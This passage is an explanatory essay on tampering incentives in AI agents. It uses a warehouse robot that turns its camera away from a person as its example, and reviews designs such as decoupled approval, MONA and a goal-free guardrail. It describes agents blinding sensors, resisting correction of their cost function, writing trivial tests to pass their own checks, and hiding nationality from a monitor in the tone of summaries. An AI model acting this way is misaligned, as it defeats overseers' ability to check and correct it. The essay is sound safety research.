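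The second theorem still applies, because the reader might learn to predict what ceiling cameras would show, and miss a person under a shelf. But this gap would be much smaller than the one the robot started with. In a working warehouse without ceiling cameras, the robot could not widen the gap by turning its own camera, as long as its model still included the person.

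## Objectives that give no credit for tampering

Belief-based costs make it harder for the warehouse robot to lower its guardrail cost with false data. Another approach is to change the objective so that the robot gains nothing from tampering, even if tampering is easy. Researchers have found and compared such objectives using causal influence diagrams, the graphs of decisions, events and scores that Everitt and colleagues used to analyze tampering.

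### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a simple test for diagrams with one decision. The diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable, and on from the variable to the score. In the warehouse, one such chain is

action → camera direction → encoded state → guardrail cost.

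A chain makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. The test is to keep the other effects of the robot's best plan but give the camera the direction it would have had under some other decision. If the expected cost changes, the robot has an incentive to control the camera's direction. The camera plan costs 1, and the same drive would cost 11 with the camera still on the aisle, so the incentive exists.

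An older criterion, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), tested only whether the agent would benefit if it could set a variable freely. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this overstates the agent's incentives, because it includes changes the agent cannot make.

The older criterion is still useful because a missing arrow is only the designers' assumption. In some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code, yet few designers would have drawn an arrow from the player's moves to the code that computes the score. If the designers bolt down the robot's camera and delete the arrow, the newer test stops flagging the camera's direction, but the older one still flags it as something the robot would use if the bolt came loose.

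The designs in this section stop changes to a variable from affecting the agent's score, whereas bolting the camera stops the agent's actions from affecting the variable. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, so it may get more reward by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward. But the model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before reading the earlier posts. If its training data include the effect of those posts, the incentive can return.

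### Scoring the future with today's cost function

This approach works well against cost-function tampering. Let C(s; θ) be the cost of state s under a function with parameters θ, and let θ(t) be the parameters installed at time t. A standard agent at time k minimizes

Σ C(s(t); θ(t)),

where the sum runs over future steps, so it can gain by changing θ. Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with a solution from 2007, which he proposed for agents that can rewrite their own code. The agent scores every future state with the function it has now:

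Σ C(s(t); θ(k)).

Suppose the warehouse robot considers rewriting its guardrail to return 0 and then driving past the person. The current guardrail still gives that drive a cost of 10, so the robot gains nothing from the rewriting.

If someone changes the function, the agent's aims change too. In the gridworld with two adjustable numbers, an agent might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. Its behavior depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans.

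An agent that considers future changes to its reward function foresees that its later self will pursue something else. That outcome scores poorly under its current function, so the agent has a reason to preserve that function. In the gridworld, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, this agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the tile that flips the numbers. The designers can't correct the agent, even though it has not rewritten anything.

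If an agent ignores later changes to its function, it plans as if it would choose all its future actions by its current function. It has no reason to seek or resist a correction. In the gridworld, it neither avoids the user nor flips the numbers, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

These results depend on assumptions about the function:

| Assumption | Needed if the agent considers later changes | Needed if it ignores them | How it could fail |
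|---|---|---|---|
| The function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Yes | Yes | The agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate |
| The cost of a state doesn't depend on which function is installed at the time | Yes | Yes | The function gives a low cost to having a particular function installed |
| The installed function contains no information about how the world will develop | Yes | No | The agent changes its function because the user's reaction would be informative |

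Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. Both matter for a guardrail. An indifferent agent accepts a correction if it happens to meet the user, but it won't seek one, and it won't try to avoid damaging the function either.

LeCun's planner could easily be an indifferent agent. The configurator may change the weights on the cost terms between tasks, but if the planner evaluates the whole plan with the current weights, it has no reason to influence how they are set next.

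None of this stops the camera plan. Today's guardrail returns 0 for a future encoded state that shows only a wall, and the total is still 1. The chain through the camera's direction doesn't pass through θ, so fixing θ leaves it intact. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem and suggest combining current-function optimization with belief-based costs.

### Learning a cost the agent cannot influence

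A better agent would expect corrections and plan for them without trying to steer them. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such an agent. Both make the learning process uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues define the term.

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended cost function as a fixed but unknown fact, and whatever the user tells it as evidence about that fact. It can't change the fact, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make the evidence more informative. In the gridworld, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and gathers them. If the gridworld also had a source of advice that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would not update its beliefs on that advice.

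The agent must know how the evidence relates to the truth. This is difficult because it never observes the intended function and so can't learn the relation from experience. The designers have to specify it. One possible assumption, that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, is a poor description of feedback the agent has corrupted. Suppose warehouse staff rate the robot's drives, and the robot assumes that raters always see everything. It will then treat a good rating from someone who didn't see a near miss as evidence that near misses are acceptable. A wrong assumption can also make the agent dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

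The other method uses a counterfactual. The designers choose a simple, safe policy, and the agent minimizes the cost function that users would have given it if it had followed that policy. In the gridworld, an agent following the safe policy might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the user would then have set the numbers to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Tampering with the actual numbers would not change this prediction.

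Here the designers don't have to specify how evidence relates to the truth, since the agent can learn how users respond. But the agent may ignore a real correction that users would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the safe policy keeps the warehouse robot parked at the door, nobody would have complained about it driving in the aisle, so the robot may ignore that complaint.

Both kinds of agent still have an incentive to seek information. Designers usually want this, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn their preferences. Both kinds can also require a lot of computation. But an agent that is unsure of its final cost function has a reason to avoid side effects that some possible function would penalize.

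### Rejecting rewards that are too predictable

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier tried to remove the incentive by restricting which actions an agent may take. Their agent uses its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u, and it makes two forecasts of the reward r in any state s. B(r | s) is the probability of observing r, which takes broken or rigged sensors into account. C(r | s) is the probability that r is what the true utility function assigns to the state. The agent may take an action only if

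B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over states and candidate utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by falsifying it.

Their example is a chess agent that doesn't yet know the rules. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing has a utility of −1 and a one-third chance that it has a utility of 1. A neutral position has a utility of 0 either way. Without the restriction, the agent's best plan is to lose the game and rig its sensor to report 1. It would treat the false report as proof that losing is good, so it gives this plan a value of 1. The restriction forbids the plan, because the agent is certain that it would observe 1 but thinks there is only a one-third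 chance that losing has a utility of 1. With a working sensor, losing has an expected utility of ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation in which an agent chose among 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor. One kind of sensor always reported the maximum reward of 3, and an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with that sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor worked.

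This method is attractive because nobody has to list the possible tricks. But the proof covers only one action and one reward, and the two forecasts must agree whenever the sensor works. To make them agree, the designers need some states in which they know the sensor works. Two such states were enough in the simulation, though a warehouse would presumably need many more.

The restriction can also allow a broken sensor. In the neutral chess position, the agent expects a reward of 0 under both hypotheses, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. A similar test for the warehouse robot would forbid turning the camera away from a person if the robot still believed the person was there. But it would allow the robot to disable the guardrail in an aisle it was sure was empty, and the guardrail might still be disabled when the robot reached the next aisle.

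### How many cameras are enough

All these designs have to assume some limit on tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that Everitt and others proved in 2017 that learning is impossible if feedback can be corrupted in arbitrary ways. For instance, an agent cannot learn if every signal reads the same whatever it does.

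The 2017 paper also proposed a partial solution: giving the agent feedback about situations other than the one it is in. The agent can then learn about a place where the sensor is broken from feedback it receives elsewhere. Redundant sensors work on a similar principle. If the robot can corrupt at most q cameras, a majority vote among 2q + 1 cameras will be right.

But q depends on how much effort the robot will put into blinding cameras. Suppose blinding each camera takes an effort of 1, and waiting still carries a penalty of 4. The guardrail could follow the majority of the cameras, or stop the robot if any camera shows a person.

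| Cameras on the aisle | Cost of fooling a majority vote | Cost of fooling every camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

With a majority vote, it takes nine cameras to make waiting clearly better for the robot. If any camera can stop it, five are enough, but a false alarm from any one of them will also stop the robot. Both figures assume that the robot has to blind the cameras one at a time. If the cameras share a power switch, or if one stack of crates can hide the person from all of them, adding more cameras may not help.

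### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues turned the idea of separate feedback into a practical training method called decoupled approval. In ordinary training with approval, an agent takes an action and a supervisor scores it. If the action tampers with the score, the agent learns to tamper. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

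Suppose the supervisor gives driving safely a score of 1 and pressing a certain button a score of 0. Pressing the button adds 5 to whatever score the agent receives next. An ordinary agent gets 1 for driving safely and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now let p be the probability that the action it carries out is the button press. With decoupled approval, the average scores are

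driving safely: 1 + 5p,

pressing the button: 0 + 5p.

Pressing the button raises both scores equally, so driving safely always scores 1 higher. The supervisor only needs to know that pressing the button doesn't help with the task, not that it tampers with anything.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training, assuming that tampering shifts all scores by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the average update. They also made a version for Q-learning, but it can converge to tampering unless it corrects for how often the agent asks about each action.

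Kumar and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where the distance between two movable blocks, which they call the base block and the offset block, can store a number. To write a new number, the system moves only the offset block, placing it relative to the base block's original position. If the agent pushes the offset block, the error lasts only until the system writes the next number, but pushing the base block shifts every later number by the same amount, which is the kind of corruption the proof allows.

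In these tests, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did well at the task. The approval came from a program that always gave accurate scores, so the experiments don't show how the method would do with a supervisor who makes mistakes.

The assumption of equal shifts is also strong. Suppose the button adds 5 only when the agent asks about the button. Driving safely then averages 1 and pressing the button averages 5p, so pressing the button scores higher when p is above 0.2. Influence on people may well work this way, since if an agent persuades someone to like a particular action, that person will approve of it more than other actions.

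Decoupled approval could help train the fast policy in LeCun's design. It would help the planner much less, because the planner doesn't learn from a supervisor's scores. The planner computes each plan's cost itself, from the states the plan is predicted to produce.

### An agent that can block a camera

Another method based on approval limits how far ahead the agent optimizes. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximize only the sum of the reward for its current action, r_I, and an overseer's approval, r_A, based on how useful the overseer thinks the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

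In a diagram of how an ordinary agent's action affects its score, arrows lead from the action to the score through all future states and rewards. For a MONA agent, they lead only through the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that will raise its rewards later, but it still has an incentive to fool the overseer now.

One of the experiments is close to the camera plan. On a small board, usually four squares by four, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera points along the bottom row toward the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per step. There are two boxes, so the agent can block the camera's view with one, then push both into the hole and collect almost 2 points instead of almost 1. By the designers' measure, the first box is worth 1 and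 the second −1, so pushing in both scores 0.

The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that optimized over a long enough horizon blocked the camera. The result was the same with exact calculation on the small board and with a neural network trained by PPO. MONA can also correct an agent that has already learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always did this, training with MONA stopped it in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

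The approval came from the values of an ideal policy, with varying amounts of random noise added. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, which brought it closer to the horizon at which it would start to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave good performance without blocking. The safe horizon was longer in a variant where blocking the view took two or three boxes. Designers of a real robot wouldn't know how many steps the easiest trick takes, so they would have to guess the safe horizon cautiously.

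Farquhar and colleagues also tried MONA on language models, including a task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested its code only on an already sorted list and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent got less reward in training but did better on separate tests of whether the code worked.

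A loan task shows more clearly how much the method lowers an agent's score. The model summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The correct answers always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their finances only 70% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, an agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't catch.

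The designers wanted this lower score, but MONA can also rule out good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a blunder and which an overseer would probably not have approved. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing problems as they appear is usually enough.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision of a frozen model that read the summary, the agent again learned to include the nationality without the monitor detecting it. LeCun's critic learns from the costs that followed past states, so using it as the source of approval would bring back much of the incentive that MONA removes.

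With a different source of approval, the method would stop the simplest form of the camera plan. Turning the camera has an immediate cost of 1 and earns no approval, and the robot gets no credit for the later drive that the turn makes possible. But the plan would still work if a single step were long enough to include both the turn and the drive. A one-step horizon would also remove most of the planning from LeCun's agent, because the overseer would have to supply the foresight that he wants from the world model.

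### A guardrail without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and the system would block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero the same year to develop the idea.

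A predictor like this could still influence the world through its answers, even though it has no camera to turn and no cost that seeing a wall would lower. The 2019 paper on influence diagrams considers a question-answering system that is rewarded for being right. If people trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and so come true. In the diagram, the answer affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the reward.

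*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* analyzes a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed. The operators flip a coin for each question they ask the system. On heads, they read the answer and give a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets its reward once the truth is known. The system can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no influence on the world.

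For a guardrail, tails would mean carrying out a plan without checking the predictor's assessment of it. That is acceptable in a test warehouse with dummies, but not in a real one. Training the predictor only on records from before it was in use would also prevent its answers from affecting its training data, but its predictions about new robots would then be based on old data.

The larger problem is the agent on the other side of the guardrail. The warehouse robot still has goals, and a blocked plan means waiting at a cost of 4. This creates a new chain:

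action → evidence → predicted harm → permission → task cost.

The robot can therefore gain by manipulating the predictor's input, even though the predictor itself is indifferent. Suppose the predictor receives only the latest image, and the robot has turned its camera to the wall. A good predictor will then use the base rate of someone being in the aisle, which was 10% in the earlier example. A strict limit on the chance of harm would still stop the robot, but it may go ahead if the designers have raised the limit to 20% to keep deliveries moving. If the robot instead hung up a convincing photograph of an empty aisle, it could get past even a strict limit, unless the predictor's input also showed that the robot had just hung it there.

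A planner can also keep submitting plans until one passes. This is a search for errors in the predictor, like the search for errors in the world model that produced adversarial plans. Limiting the number of submissions and hiding the predictor's estimates from the planner would both help.

Bengio has said that the guardrail needs to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That intelligence should make the guardrail better at recognizing a photograph or a suspicious turn of the camera. But the predictor can't determine who is in the aisle if no sensor has recorded them, so the designers would also have to make the robot stop when the predictor can't determine this.
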